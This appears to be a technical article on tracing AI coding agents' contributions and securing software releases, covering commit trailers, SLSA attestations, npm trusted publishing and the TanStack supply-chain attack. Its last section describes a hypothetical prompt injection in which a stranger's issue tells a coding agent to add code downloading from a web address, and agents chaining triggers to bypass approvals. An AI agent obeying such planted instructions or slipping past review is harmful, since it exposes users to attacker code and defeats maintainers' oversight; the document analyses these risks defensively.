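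GitHub's *About commit signature verification* explains that a committer's signature doesn't guarantee that the named author agreed to the commit. GitHub flags this with the label "Partially verified" only if the author has turned on a stricter setting. A commit also stays "Verified" after the owner of its signing key revokes the key. This keeps old history stable when people change keys, but commits that a thief signed before the owner revoked the key also stay "Verified".

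### Accounts, trailers and session links

The most reliable way to record that an agent wrote a change is to have the agent commit from its own bot account and sign the commit. Copilot's cloud agent is listed as the author of its commits, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. It has also signed every commit since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). An outsider who puts Copilot's name on a commit can't add Copilot's signature.

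When an agent works under a developer's account, the only sign of its work is usually a commit trailer, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude", and the developer controls whether it appears. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace the trailer with any text, that the coding tool Cursor lets them turn its trailer off, and that Microsoft changed the default for Copilot's trailer in three consecutive releases of Visual Studio Code.

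A trailer can also give a tool too much credit. heise online's *WTF* reported that a Microsoft default setting credited Copilot as co-author after any use of it, even to complete a line of code. Some users deleted the credit and found it restored in the published commit. The kernel's "Assisted-by" trailer, described below, does not label the tool an author, but it also applies to the whole commit, however small the tool's part.

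Copilot's cloud agent adds another trailer, which links to the log of the session that produced the commit. A reviewer can follow the link to see which tools the agent used and the reasoning it recorded. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, anyone with access to the repository can read these logs by default, and nobody can delete them. Sessions on a developer's own machine are private unless she shares them, and she can delete them.

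### Records for individual lines

Commit-level marks are too coarse when Ana and an agent edit the same file before committing. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a record of which lines came from which conversation with a model. The central part might look like this for the week 53 fix:

```
"path": "src/weeks.py",
"conversations": [{
  "url": "https://agent.example.com/sessions/12",
  "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "provider/model-version" },
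  "ranges": [{ "start_line": 42, "end_line": 67,
               "content_hash": "murmur3:9f2e8a1b" }]
}]
```

The contributor can be "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". The line numbers apply only to the record's commit. To trace a line, a maintainer uses Git to find the commit that last changed it, opens the record for that commit and looks for the range that includes the line. The content hash, a digest of the lines, helps find a block that has moved, but it stops matching after any edit to the block, even if a formatting program only changes the spaces.

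Agent Trace is still an early request for comments. Its formal schema requires a two-part version number such as "1.0", so its own examples, marked "0.1.0", would fail validation. Cursor deliberately left open where to store the records and how to handle rewritten commits. One implementation, *agent-trace CLI*, keeps the records on the developer's computer and can share them as Git notes, which are comments attached to a commit without changing it. The format has no signature of its own, so a reader has to trust the tool that wrote the record.

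### What survives a merge

GitHub's default merge keeps the original commits, with their authors, messages and signatures. Many projects prefer a tidier history, so they rewrite the commits by squashing, which combines all of a pull request's commits into one, or by rebasing, which copies each commit onto the newest version of the main branch.

GitHub warns that squashing commits loses the information about who authored the original ones. Since 2019, it has listed every author in the pull request as a co-author of the combined commit, which usually keeps their names in the history (*Improved attribution when squashing commits*, 2019). But if Copilot wrote three commits and Ana corrected two of its mistakes in a fourth, the history no longer shows who wrote which lines.

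| Mark | Who writes it | What it covers | After squashing on GitHub | After rebasing on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed bot account | The agent's platform | One commit | The bot becomes a co-author; its signature is gone | The author stays; the commit is no longer Verified |
| "Co-authored-by" trailer | The tool, unless the user turns it off | One commit | Stays if the combined message keeps it | Stays |
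| "Assisted-by" trailer | The person submitting, or the agent | One commit | Stays if the combined message keeps it | Stays |
| Session link | The agent's platform | One commit and the session behind it | Stays if the combined message keeps it | Stays |
| Agent Trace record | The coding tool | Ranges of lines | Still refers to the old commits | Still refers to the old commits |

When a developer rebases locally, Git can copy notes to the new commits, but only if she has configured which notes to copy. Later edits are a problem for every kind of mark. For example, a trailer stays in the history after people have rewritten most of the agent's code, and it doesn't show how much of that code remains.

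### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

At a meeting of Linux kernel maintainers in late 2025, the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written position on AI tools. Attendees agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. The resulting document came out with Linux 7.0. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, Levin had promised to write the rules down but made no commitment to enforce them.

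Linux kernel contributors add a "Signed-off-by" trailer to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The trailer is a plain-text legal statement, unrelated to the cryptographic signature. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add it, since only a human can legally certify this. The person submitting the change must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign off personally and take full responsibility. An assistant that finds a bug must write and test a fix and state what it couldn't test, but must never send anything itself.

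The required disclosure has become less detailed. At first the trailer named the tool and the model version, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus". In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed replacing this with "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names gave "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and added little useful information. By September the document used the shorter form.

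Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, who prepared the change, had asked for wider agreement first. He said at least one maintainer was removing the trailers before accepting patches, which defeats the policy whatever the trailer contains. In the same discussion, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording how the contributor had used the model, for example "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". This would be more useful to a reviewer than a brand name, because tests need closer review when the same model wrote both them and the code.

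### Studies of agent-written pull requests

Most research on agents' contributions draws on *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents from 116,211 repositories, up to August 1, 2025. It also includes a smaller set, with reviews and code changes, of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars.

Different agents are identified in different ways. According to *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts. Cursor appears as the committer, and Codex is identified through its connection to GitHub. Claude Code works under the developer's account, so AIDev can identify it only by its trailer and misses its changes when a developer turns the trailer off. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) selects repositories by branch names that begin with "codex/",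 "copilot/" or "cursor/", but any contributor can give a branch such a name.

Reported acceptance rates vary with the pull requests each study counts. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars. Maintainers merged 61% of them. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers only bug fixes and leaves out Codex, because the researchers couldn't tell what Codex had contributed. Maintainers rejected 46% of the 3,225 fixes in that study. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) includes only pull requests that someone other than the creator reviewed or commented on. Copilot's acceptance rate in that study was 68%.

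Much of the variation comes from the mix of agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports averages of 67% for Cursor and 66% for Claude Code, while Codex exceeded 80% for both new features and bug fixes. Codex accounts for about two-thirds of AIDev's smaller set, so an overall average from that set mostly reflects Codex.

People's pull requests are merged more often than agents'. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two earlier comparisons, one of which found that maintainers merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than other pull requests by the same developers in the same projects. Agent pull requests commonly failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or their builds or tests failed. All of these rates describe agents from mid-2025 or earlier. Today's agents are far better, so the rates are a poor guide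 to the quality of their work.

### How much agent work goes uncounted

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories for several kinds of traces left by coding agents. They found 850,157 Claude Code commits in the October 2025 copy. A search for the agent's account alone, the signal most adoption studies rely on, found 28,154, or 3.3% of that total. The larger count is still a minimum because it leaves out commits without any of these traces.

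Counting pull requests and counting commits also give nearly opposite results. AIDev has 814,522 pull requests by Codex and 5,137 by Claude Code, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits by Codex. Their explanation is that Codex proposes changes through pull requests, which projects then squash, removing its name from the history, while Claude Code commits directly. AIDev missed 79% of the repositories where they found Claude Code commits from the period it covers.

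The comparison groups also contain agent work. Ghaleb found that at least 5% of the pull requests labeled as human in AIDev disclose an agent's help in their text. *Agentic Much?* (2026) adds that some tools never add a credit to their work, and that agent use may be higher in companies, where employers pay for the tools, than in open-source projects.

### Detecting agents without marks

Because marks are easy to lose, a project might try to recognise an agent's work from the code itself. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. They used the marks to label each commit as an agent's work or not, removed the marks, and trained programs to tell the two groups apart in repositories left out of the training data.

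The best program, given one agent commit and one human commit at random, ranked the agent's higher 86% of the time. But agents had written only 5.9% of the commits, and the program's precision, the share of flagged commits that agents wrote, was 33%. In 100,000 commits with the same share of agent work, 5,900 would be by agents. The program would flag about 8,800 commits, of which about 2,900 would be by agents, and it would miss the other 3,000 agent commits. The true precision could be higher, because some commits counted as human may be unmarked agent work.

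Ghaleb's results look much better, with a score of 0.89 out of 1 for telling agents' pull requests from people's. But he used equal numbers of each, which hides the problem of false alarms, and whole pull requests contain more text to judge than single commits.

Both studies found that agents' changes can be identified mainly from how the agents describe them. In a typical repository, Claude Code's commit messages had a median length of 73 words, compared with 10 for people's. When the best program had only the code, its ranking score fell from 86% to 72%, where 50% is chance. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size and message length, their main detector scored 54%. GPT-6 Sol, a recent language model, did no better overall than the specially trained programs.

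These tests were also easier than the real task, because the researchers removed marks from commits whose developers had willingly disclosed the agent. Someone who wants to hide an agent's involvement can ask it to write shorter commit messages. A program trained without any Claude Code commits, using a threshold set on other agents, found 0.5% of the Claude Code commits. Such a program can suggest which commits to review first, but its results are not a sound basis for accusing a contributor.

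Horikawa and colleagues describe a case where a maintainer had to judge by appearance whether an agent had written a change. A pull request to an open-source media player changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no record of an agent's involvement. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that they had used AI only to complete lines of code, and nothing in the commits could confirm or refute this.

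### The case for labelling

The best argument for labels is that if a model version turns out to introduce a particular flaw, a project that recorded versions can list the commits that version helped with and recheck them. A search for the kernel's new trailer would return every commit that any model had helped with, so Brauner's argument that the version adds little is weak on this point. Projects that dislike the advertising could keep the version in a separate record instead of the commit message.

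Labels also change how people read code. Li and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which developers who knew that code came from an AI searched and checked more. They did better on some tasks, but it took them more mental effort.

A careless or dishonest contributor may leave the label out. Horikawa and colleagues suggest an automated check for the trailer. The check can't establish whether the trailer is true, but a project can require every contributor to state whether they used an agent. Leaving an agent out then requires a false statement. Fewer people will make one, and the project has a clear reason to act if it finds out. A pipeline should never give unlabelled changes more access than labelled ones, since that would reward people for hiding their agents.

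Another objection is that "written by an agent" is often only partly true. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45% of merged Claude Code pull requests needed further changes before merging, some to fix bugs. A label that describes the work, as Ryabitsev's does, is more accurate than one that names an author. Precision matters less for recall, because a maintainer looking for one model's mistakes would rather check a few extra commits than miss some.

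Reviewers may also treat labelled work unfairly. The lower acceptance rates are consistent with that, but they could equally reflect larger or worse changes. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that shows reviewers the same change with and without the label. The concern is reasonable even without such evidence, because knowing that an agent was involved can prompt prejudice as well as extra checking. People can feel strongly about the trailers, as with the kernel maintainer who strips them.

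The date library's maintainers can avoid much of this by requiring the same tests and review for every change and using the label mainly to trace changes later. They could ask about agent use in the pull request template and record the answer, the model version and any session link in the merge commit message. They should also turn off squash and rebase merging so that Copilot's signed commits keep their signatures.

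## Signed build records and what they prove

The labels on the date library's commits stay in its repository, but most users see only the package they install. An ordinary package doesn't show which commit it came from or whether the project's own workflow built it. An attestation can connect the package to a commit and a workflow if somebody checks it.

### The parts of an attestation

Suppose the maintainers release version 2.4.1 with the week 53 fix. An attestation for this release contains the digest of the package file, which identifies that exact file, and a claim about it, for instance that the release workflow built it from a particular commit. The signer, usually the build platform or a program running on it, signs the digest and the claim together so that nobody can attach the claim to a different file.

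A verifier then has to check the claim against a policy, such as accepting the package only if it comes from the maintainers' repository. The verifier can be the registry, the user's installer or a separate monitoring service. Without a policy, a valid signature proves little, because an attacker can build a malicious package in their own repository and get a valid signature for it.

Most open-source projects that publish attestations rely on in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore. in-toto defines the statement that links a digest to a claim, such as a build record, a test result or a code review. The statement includes a type so the verifier knows which fields to expect.

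SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines the fields of a build record and ranks how far a reader can rely on it. At Build Level 1, a record exists. At Level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and the verifier can authenticate the record. At Level 3, the platform must also prevent builds from influencing each other or accessing the signing key. SLSA doesn't cover code quality or producers who publish malware on purpose, and a package's level is independent of its dependencies' levels.

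The build job signs its statement using Sigstore. Traditionally, a project had to protect a private signing key for years. With Sigstore, the job creates a new key and presents its identity token to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a short-lived certificate linking the key to the job. After signing, the job can throw the key away. A public log records the signature, so the verifier can check that the job signed while the certificate was valid.

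The certificate also contains details from the identity token. According to a copy of Sigstore's documentation in Debian's source archive, a build platform should supply the repository, commit and branch, while the event that triggered the build and the address of the run are optional. A policy that depends on the triggering event will therefore not work with every platform.

### Publishing without a stored key

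Trusted publishing uses the same identity token to replace the publishing key. npm has offered it to all projects since July 31, 2025, and PyPI and RubyGems have it too. If the maintainers publish a JavaScript edition of the date library on npm, a release takes these steps:

1. A maintainer registers the repository, the workflow's filename and, optionally, an environment on npm's website. She does this once.
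2. When the release job is ready to publish, it requests an identity token from GitHub with npm as the audience.
3. npm checks GitHub's signature and compares the token's claims with the registration.
4. If they match, npm gives the job a short-lived publishing token.
5. The npm program signs a provenance record through Sigstore and uploads it with the package.

The last step is automatic for public packages from public repositories on GitHub and GitLab.

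Registering a workflow doesn't block other ways of publishing. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) said that npm would then accept a package only from the authorised workflow. But according to npm's current guide, stored tokens and manual uploads still work until a maintainer selects the setting that disallows tokens. A project that skips this setting and keeps an old token is still exposed to the kind of theft that affected Cline.

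The registration also has no field for the branch or the event. If the maintainers fill in only the required fields, a member could edit `release.yml` on a test branch and publish from there, because the filename still matches. Naming the "release" environment in the registration prevents this, because GitHub lets only the main branch use that environment and requires a second maintainer's approval.

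An attacker who takes over a maintainer's npm account could register a different workflow. Since June 2026, according to GitHub, npm has put high-impact accounts into read-only mode for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. The delay gives the owner time to notice, but an attacker who already has the password and second factor wouldn't trigger it.

### A provenance record for the date library

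A SLSA record for version 2.4.1 might look like this, shortened and with invented values:

```
subject:               dates 2.4.1, sha512:8d1f5c...
externalParameters
  repository:          datelib/dates
  workflow file:       .github/workflows/release.yml
  ref:                 refs/heads/main
internalParameters
  event_name:          workflow_dispatch
  repository_id:       3003
resolvedDependencies:  datelib/dates, gitCommit:41b7e9...
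builder:               GitHub-hosted runner
invocationId:          run 5120, attempt 1
```

The subject is the package and its digest. Users of the platform can control the external parameters, so SLSA requires verifiers to check them. The platform sets the internal parameters, and verifiers may ignore them. The resolved dependencies include the exact commit, and the invocation ID can be used to find the run's log.

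The workflow file, the branch and the event are most relevant to a build's origin. GitHub labels a manual start "workflow_dispatch" and lists it among the internal parameters. A verifier that follows SLSA's minimum rules wouldn't look at those parameters, so a maintainer who cares how a release started has to add that check.

| Question about version 2.4.1 | Answer in the record |
|---|---|
| Which commit did the job start from? | 41b7e9... |
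| Which workflow ran, and on which branch? | release.yml on main |
| What started the run? | A manual start |
| Which account started it? | Missing (the format has optional fields for account IDs) |
| Who asked for the week 53 fix? | Missing |
| Did an agent write it, and what had the agent read? | Missing |
| Who approved the fix and the release? | Missing |
| Which files did the job load from a cache? | Missing |

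The signed build record omits the newcomer who reported the bug, the agent that fixed it, and the two maintainers who approved the fix and the release. GitHub's records of the issue, the pull request and the agent's session contain some of this information, but somebody has to link those records to the release.

Builders may add their own fields, and SLSA gives a flag for code review as an example. But a verifier must ignore any field it doesn't recognise, so a project can't expect most users to benefit from an added field.

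SLSA build records omit the cache by design, because SLSA treats traffic between a build and its cache as part of the platform's internal operation. A reader has to identify the builder from the record and already know whether it isolates its caches. SLSA also doesn't require the record to list every dependency, even at Level 3.

These fields are also only as reliable as the process that fills them in. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* advises developers to treat the format as a contract for exchanging evidence and to get the evidence from systems that observed the build.

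### Evidence about the source

The build record identifies a commit but doesn't show how the commit got onto the main branch. In November 2025, SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 with a source track to cover this. SLSA's *Source* sets four levels:

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The project keeps its code in a version control system |
| 2 | Branch history is continuous, and the platform issues a record for each new version |
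| 3 | The platform enforces the project's own rules, such as required tests, without gaps |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches |

From Level 2, the platform has to record who changed a branch and when, at the time of the change, and prevent anyone from rewriting the branch's history. If an administrator switches off a required test for an afternoon, the project's record of continuously enforcing that rule ends, and a new one has to start from a later commit. The years of enforcement before the gap therefore don't count as evidence for a commit made during it.

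The platform issues a signed summary of the commit's level, so users don't have to read all these records. A verifier can check the summary alongside the build record. The specification's list of values for the summary stops at Level 3, apparently an oversight. SLSA leaves the format of the detailed source records to each platform, so tools written for one platform may not be able to read another's records.

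SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so at Level 4, if Copilot opens a pull request under its own account, two maintainers have to review it. If the agent on Ana's laptop opens the same pull request with her credentials, the platform counts Ana as the submitter, and only one other maintainer has to review it. The rule therefore requires less human review when the agent is hidden. The date library's maintainers could correct this by requiring two reviewers other than the submitter for any change labelled as an agent's, but an unlabelled change would still need only one.

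The specification also lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review, and gives Dependabot as an example. A robot qualifies only if no single person can influence its identity or codebase. It is unclear whether a coding agent could meet that condition. An issue filed by a stranger may change what the agent does without changing its code, and the agent's behaviour matters more here. Projects should keep coding agents out of this exemption.

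### The TanStack release

TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building web applications, had already adopted trusted publishing when an attacker targeted it on May 11, 2026. Its founder, Tanner Linsley, wrote the most detailed account of the attack, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. Times below are in UTC.

That morning, the attacker opened a pull request from a fork, with a title that described it as unfinished work on simplifying a build. TanStack's ordinary tests didn't run because a maintainer had to approve them first. But the approval rule didn't apply to another workflow, which measured how changes affected package size, because it used `pull_request_target`. That workflow fetched the fork's code and ran it.

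The workflow's author had seen the danger and put this work in a separate job with a read-only token. But GitHub doesn't use that token to control access to the cache, so the attacker's code was able to leave altered packages in a cache shared with the release workflow. Two minutes later, the attacker removed all the changes from the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch.

The malicious commit listed its author as "claude", with an invented GitHub email address, but Anthropic's agent was not involved. Anyone who counted agents' commits by author name would have attributed this one to Claude.

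Nearly eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix. According to the postmortem's timeline, this merge started the release workflow. But the postmortem also lists the run as a fourth attempt and doesn't explain the earlier three. The workflow loaded the altered packages, and the attacker's code ran inside the job, took the job's identity token, and used it to publish directly to npm. The tests failed, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but the attacker no longer needed that step.

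A second merge started another run, which loaded the same cache. Between 19:20 and 19:26, the two runs published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the official security advisory, confirms that the uploads used the project's legitimate trusted-publishing registration and that nobody had modified the release workflow.

The malicious versions searched for cloud, GitHub and npm credentials on any computer that installed them. They also looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. SLSA puts the wider spread at more than 170 packages, including some under the names of Mistral AI and UiPath. One victim, the monitoring company Grafana Labs, faced a ransom demand. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the damage stayed within the company's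 GitHub environment and didn't reach customers' production systems.

TanStack had no alarm for unexpected releases. An outside researcher reported the malware in a public issue at about 19:50, and the maintainers began responding ten minutes later. They couldn't withdraw most of the versions themselves, because npm doesn't allow this for a package that other packages depend on. They marked all 84 versions as deprecated and asked npm to remove the files, but people could still install them for some hours afterwards.

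According to the postmortem, the attacker combined published techniques and reused someone else's script, though InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) calls the attack sophisticated. Heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack has since removed the dangerous trigger, switched off the shared caches, and pinned third-party steps to exact commits. GitHub's read-only cache rule, introduced the following month, stops pull requests from writing to the main branch's cache in every project.

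### True records of a malicious release

The malicious versions had valid provenance. Their records correctly named a GitHub-hosted runner as the builder, TanStack/router as the repository and `release.yml` on the main branch as the workflow. According to SLSA, these attestations were indistinguishable from those on TanStack's genuine packages. The malware had used the stolen identity token to get a real signature from Sigstore.

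Several reports overstated what the records proved by describing the packages as having valid "SLSA Build Level 3" attestations, which would mean that the platform had isolated the builds from each other. SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. In the attack, one build planted files in another's cache and a build gained access to the platform's signing secrets, both of which Level 3 forbids.

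The right workflow had built the package, but that also didn't prove the package contained what the project meant to publish. The malware came from the cache, which the record didn't include, so a maintainer who reread every line of the recorded commit would not have found it.

SLSA maintains that the attestations were accurate and that the fault lay with the build platform. Each field was accurate, but SLSA defines provenance as an attestation that a platform produced a package by carrying out the build described in the record. The described build never reached its publishing step, and the attacker's code uploaded the packages instead. The record as a whole was therefore arguably misleading to users who relied on that definition.

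The incident also contradicts npm's guide, which still says that trusted publishing tokens "cannot be extracted or reused". But the tokens expire quickly, so the attacker needed code running in a release job for each set of uploads, which would not have been necessary with a stolen stored publishing key.

### A policy for workflow, branch and event

"Provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it", as SLSA's *Build* observes. It recommends checking the signature, digest and builder first, then comparing the other fields with expected values and rejecting any external parameter the verifier doesn't recognise. A policy for the date library could have these rules:

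| Check | Required value | Example of a release it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Same as the downloaded file | A package that someone altered after the build |
| Signature and builder | A GitHub-hosted runner | An upload from a laptop with a stolen key |
| Repository | datelib/dates | A build from a stranger's fork |
| Workflow file | release.yml | A build from a new workflow that a member added |
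| Branch | main | A build from an edited copy of release.yml on a test branch |
| Event | Manual start | A release triggered by a push |

Users also need a trustworthy way to learn the expected values. A verifier can accept the first version it sees and raise an alert when a later one differs, but this doesn't help if the first version is malicious. Maintainers can also publish the values themselves, but changing them should require two people. Otherwise, an attacker who controls one account could loosen the policy before publishing.

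For TanStack, the equivalent policy would require the repository TanStack/router, the file `release.yml`, the main branch and a push, since merges to main started its releases. All 84 malicious versions meet these conditions. Their digests also match, because the malware was already in the packages when the attacker signed the records, so the policy would have accepted them.

Changing the event rule wouldn't have helped much. If TanStack had required a manual start, the altered packages could have sat in the cache until a maintainer started the next release. That run would have had the right event and probably been started by the right person. Checking the actor wouldn't have helped much either, because the person who merged both fixes was a real maintainer doing normal work.

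The release would also have passed the source track's checks, because both merges were legitimate and the attacker's commit never reached the main branch. SLSA's reply recommends source records as a defence against a different danger, in which attackers get malicious code approved and merged.

### Checks that would have caught it

The most promising clue was in GitHub's run records, which showed that both runs that published malware had failed. A project that publishes only after its tests pass should never have a new version from a failed run. SLSA estimates that monitoring for such versions would have detected the attack within minutes.

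However, the check has to wait until the run ends. The first uploads reached npm eight seconds before their run finished, and the second set six seconds before. A registry that checked at upload would have found each run still in progress, as it would for a legitimate release. An installer could refuse any version until its run had succeeded, which would delay most releases by only a few minutes. According to SLSA, standard verification tools don't check the run's outcome.

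This would have worked because the attacker's malware mistakenly broke the tests. According to the postmortem, that was luck, since a more careful attacker could have published from a successful run and gone unnoticed for hours longer.

TanStack's workflow could also request identity tokens while it ran the tests. A project can build and test in one job that lacks this permission, then upload the finished package in a second job that runs only if the first succeeds. This setup would probably have stopped the release, because the tests failed both times. It wouldn't stop malware that passes the tests and alters the package before the second job receives it.

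A builder that really met Build Level 3 would have blocked the attack earlier, by keeping the altered packages out of the release job. SLSA makes this claim, but it is true almost by definition because the level prohibits this use of a cache, so it isn't evidence about any particular platform. On GitHub, a project currently works towards Level 3 by building through a shared reusable workflow. SLSA acknowledges that users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow. The workflow's author still has to make sure it doesn't load a cache that less trusted jobs can write to.

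An independent rebuild is a stronger check because it doesn't rely on the original pipeline. Another party builds the package from the recorded commit on its own machines and compares the result with the published file. The TanStack malware was in the published packages but not in the source, so a clean rebuild would have differed from them. The comparison works only if two untampered builds of the same commit produce identical files, and many projects would first have to remove timestamps and other small variations from their packages.

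Finally, a person can approve each upload. According to the postmortem, trusted publishing had no such review, so any code in the workflow could publish. npm has since added one, called staged publishing. A maintainer can restrict a registered workflow to staging new versions, and since September 3, 2026, new registrations allow only staging unless the maintainer also permits direct publishing. Registrations from before May 20, nine days after the attack, still allow direct publishing until somebody changes them. If the workflow had been limited to staging, the attacker could still have submitted 84 versions, but they would have needed approval from a maintainer who wasn't expecting them.

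### Origin and safety

A sceptic could conclude that provenance does more harm than good. A valid attestation makes malware look more trustworthy, and users may be less careful with a package that has passed the check.

That is a good argument against showing users a badge that suggests a package is safe. It is a weaker argument against the records, because they stop simpler attacks. A thief with an old npm token can't produce a record from TanStack's release workflow, and neither can someone who uploads an impostor package from another repository. To get past a strict policy, an attacker has to run code inside the real release job. That took several steps at TanStack, and a project can block any of them. The records also help after an attack, because an investigator can use the run number in each one to find the first log to read.

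For the week 53 release, the date library's provenance would prove that `release.yml` was started manually and ran on a particular commit, but not that the agent's fix is correct, that Ana read it, or that nothing else got into the package during the build. The maintainers can address the risk of unwanted additions by loading no cache in the release workflow and staging every version. Before approving, a second maintainer could build the package from the recorded commit on a clean machine and compare it with the staged one.

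## Carrying the origin through a chain of runs

A build record describes the run that made the package. If that run was the last of several, a change in the package may have started with an issue that a stranger filed much earlier, and the record won't show it.

### How the first origin disappears

Suppose the date library's maintainers automate every step between a bug report and the nightly package. A coding agent works on each new issue and opens pull requests from its own bot account. A merge bot merges them if the tests pass. Every night, a timer starts a job that builds and publishes the newest code.

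A stranger files an issue saying that the library can't read Welsh month names. The issue ends with an instruction to download the names from a web address whenever the library starts. The agent writes code that does this, the tests pass, and users of the nightly package soon run whatever the stranger puts at that address.

| Step | Actor GitHub reports | Earlier origin it hides |
|---|---|---|
| The issue starts the agent | The stranger | None |
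| The agent opens a pull request, which starts the tests | The agent's bot account | The stranger |
| The merge bot merges the pull request | The merge bot | The stranger and the agent |
| The timer starts the release build | Ana, who changed the default branch last spring | The stranger, the agent and the merge bot |

An investigator could trace the package back to the commit and the pull request, and to the issue if the agent mentioned it. But the release job has to decide whether to publish before anyone investigates, and its record contains only a schedule and Ana's name.

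Every account in the chain stayed within its permissions. Goel warns that an agent that chains workflow triggers can bypass the approvals a deployment normally needs. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call the result an attribution gap, where a request has valid credentials but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised. They cite an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

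Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by main subject and found two on identity and delegation and one on recording what agents did. The search wasn't exhaustive and may have missed some papers, but Rashidi found far more work on confining agents than on tracing them.

### A rule for passing on integrity levels

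A project can keep the stranger's influence visible by giving each output the lowest integrity level among its inputs, unless a named party endorses it:

```
level(output) = min { level(i) : i is an input of the run }
```

A run's inputs are everything it read that could have changed its result, including issue text, existing code, downloaded packages and cached files. A timer supplies only a time, so it doesn't affect the level. The rule extends Biba's low-water mark from one program to a series of runs.

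An endorsement must name the party giving it, the exact output and the level granted, which can't be higher than the party's own. An agent that has read the stranger's issue can't endorse the pull request, because reading the issue lowered the agent's level.

The table below applies the rule to the chain twice, using GitHub's levels from "none" to "merged". In the first version, a maintainer, Ben, reads the pull request and approves that exact commit. In the second, the merge bot acts alone. The last column shows how GitHub's integrity filter would rank the same items after an automatic merge if the maintainers had listed the agent as a trusted bot.

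| Output | With Ben's review | With automatic merging | GitHub's ranking, automatic merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | none | none | none |
| Pull request | none, until Ben endorses it | none | approved |
| Commit on main | merged | none | merged |
| Nightly package | merged, if its other inputs are too | none | Not ranked |

GitHub's filter doesn't account for what an item's author had read. According to GitHub Next, the filter's built-in list of trusted bots already includes Copilot. The stranger's instruction can therefore rise from the second-lowest level to the highest without anyone reading it.

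The maintainers could use the level to decide what the release job may do:

| Permission at release | After Ben's review | After automatic merging |
|---|---|---|
| Build the package and run the tests | Yes | Yes |
| Write to the cache that other jobs load | Yes | No |
| Request an identity token and publish | Yes | No, until a maintainer endorses the change |

GitHub's defaults make no such distinction, because both versions are scheduled runs on the default branch.

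Ben might miss the download, and then the package would be released with the level "merged". That level shows that someone with the authority to accept the change did so, and whom to ask about it later.

### When almost everything has low trust

Applied strictly, the rule soon gives almost everything the level "none". A build with 200 inputs gets that level even if the maintainers have vetted 199 of them. Once the Welsh change is on the main branch, every later build includes it, and every agent that reads the code passes the low level on to its own work.

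If the level never varies, it can't help anyone set permissions. The maintainers would either turn off the rule or endorse whatever was blocking the next release.

The maintainers can endorse the main branch as it stands on a certain date and apply the rule only to later changes. This doesn't prove that the old code is safe, but it lets them use the level to distinguish between new changes.

After that, they can keep endorsements narrow. Ben could approve one commit for the nightly package without approving it for the main release, or approve a single value without vouching for the page it came from. Narrow endorsements work for any kind of change, including new code, but each one takes a person's time. Endorsements also have to stay narrow as agents pass them on. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that a summary of an approval should cover only what the original covered, and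 that a summary of a document should never become an instruction.

Another remedy is to discard the agent's output and recompute the result from vetted inputs. A fixed program could generate the Welsh table of month names from a reviewed copy of a public language database. The issue would determine only which language the program picks from a fixed list, so the download instruction couldn't get into the package. This is the most dependable remedy because nobody has to judge each result, but it works only if a program can compute the answer. It suits generated files and version updates, but can't replace an agent that has to work out why a date is wrong.

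The maintainers can also split the job, using a fixed answer format like those in FIDES. One agent reads the issue and fills in a short form, such as "language: Welsh, missing: month names", and a second agent writes the code from the form alone. The maintainers endorse the format once instead of each answer, which saves a lot of reviewing. But a complicated bug report won't fit into such a form, and adding a free-text field for the rest would again let text from the issue reach the second agent.

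So someone still has to read the code for ordinary bug fixes. The other two remedies are useful mainly because they reduce the number of changes people have to read.

### When a merge is an endorsement

Whether a merge justifies more trust in the code depends on what someone checked first. Ben's merge is an endorsement if he had the authority to refuse, read the change, knew that it came from a stranger's issue, and approved the exact commit that went in. If he merged it just because the tests passed, he only replaced the stranger's name with his own, and GitHub's record looks the same either way.

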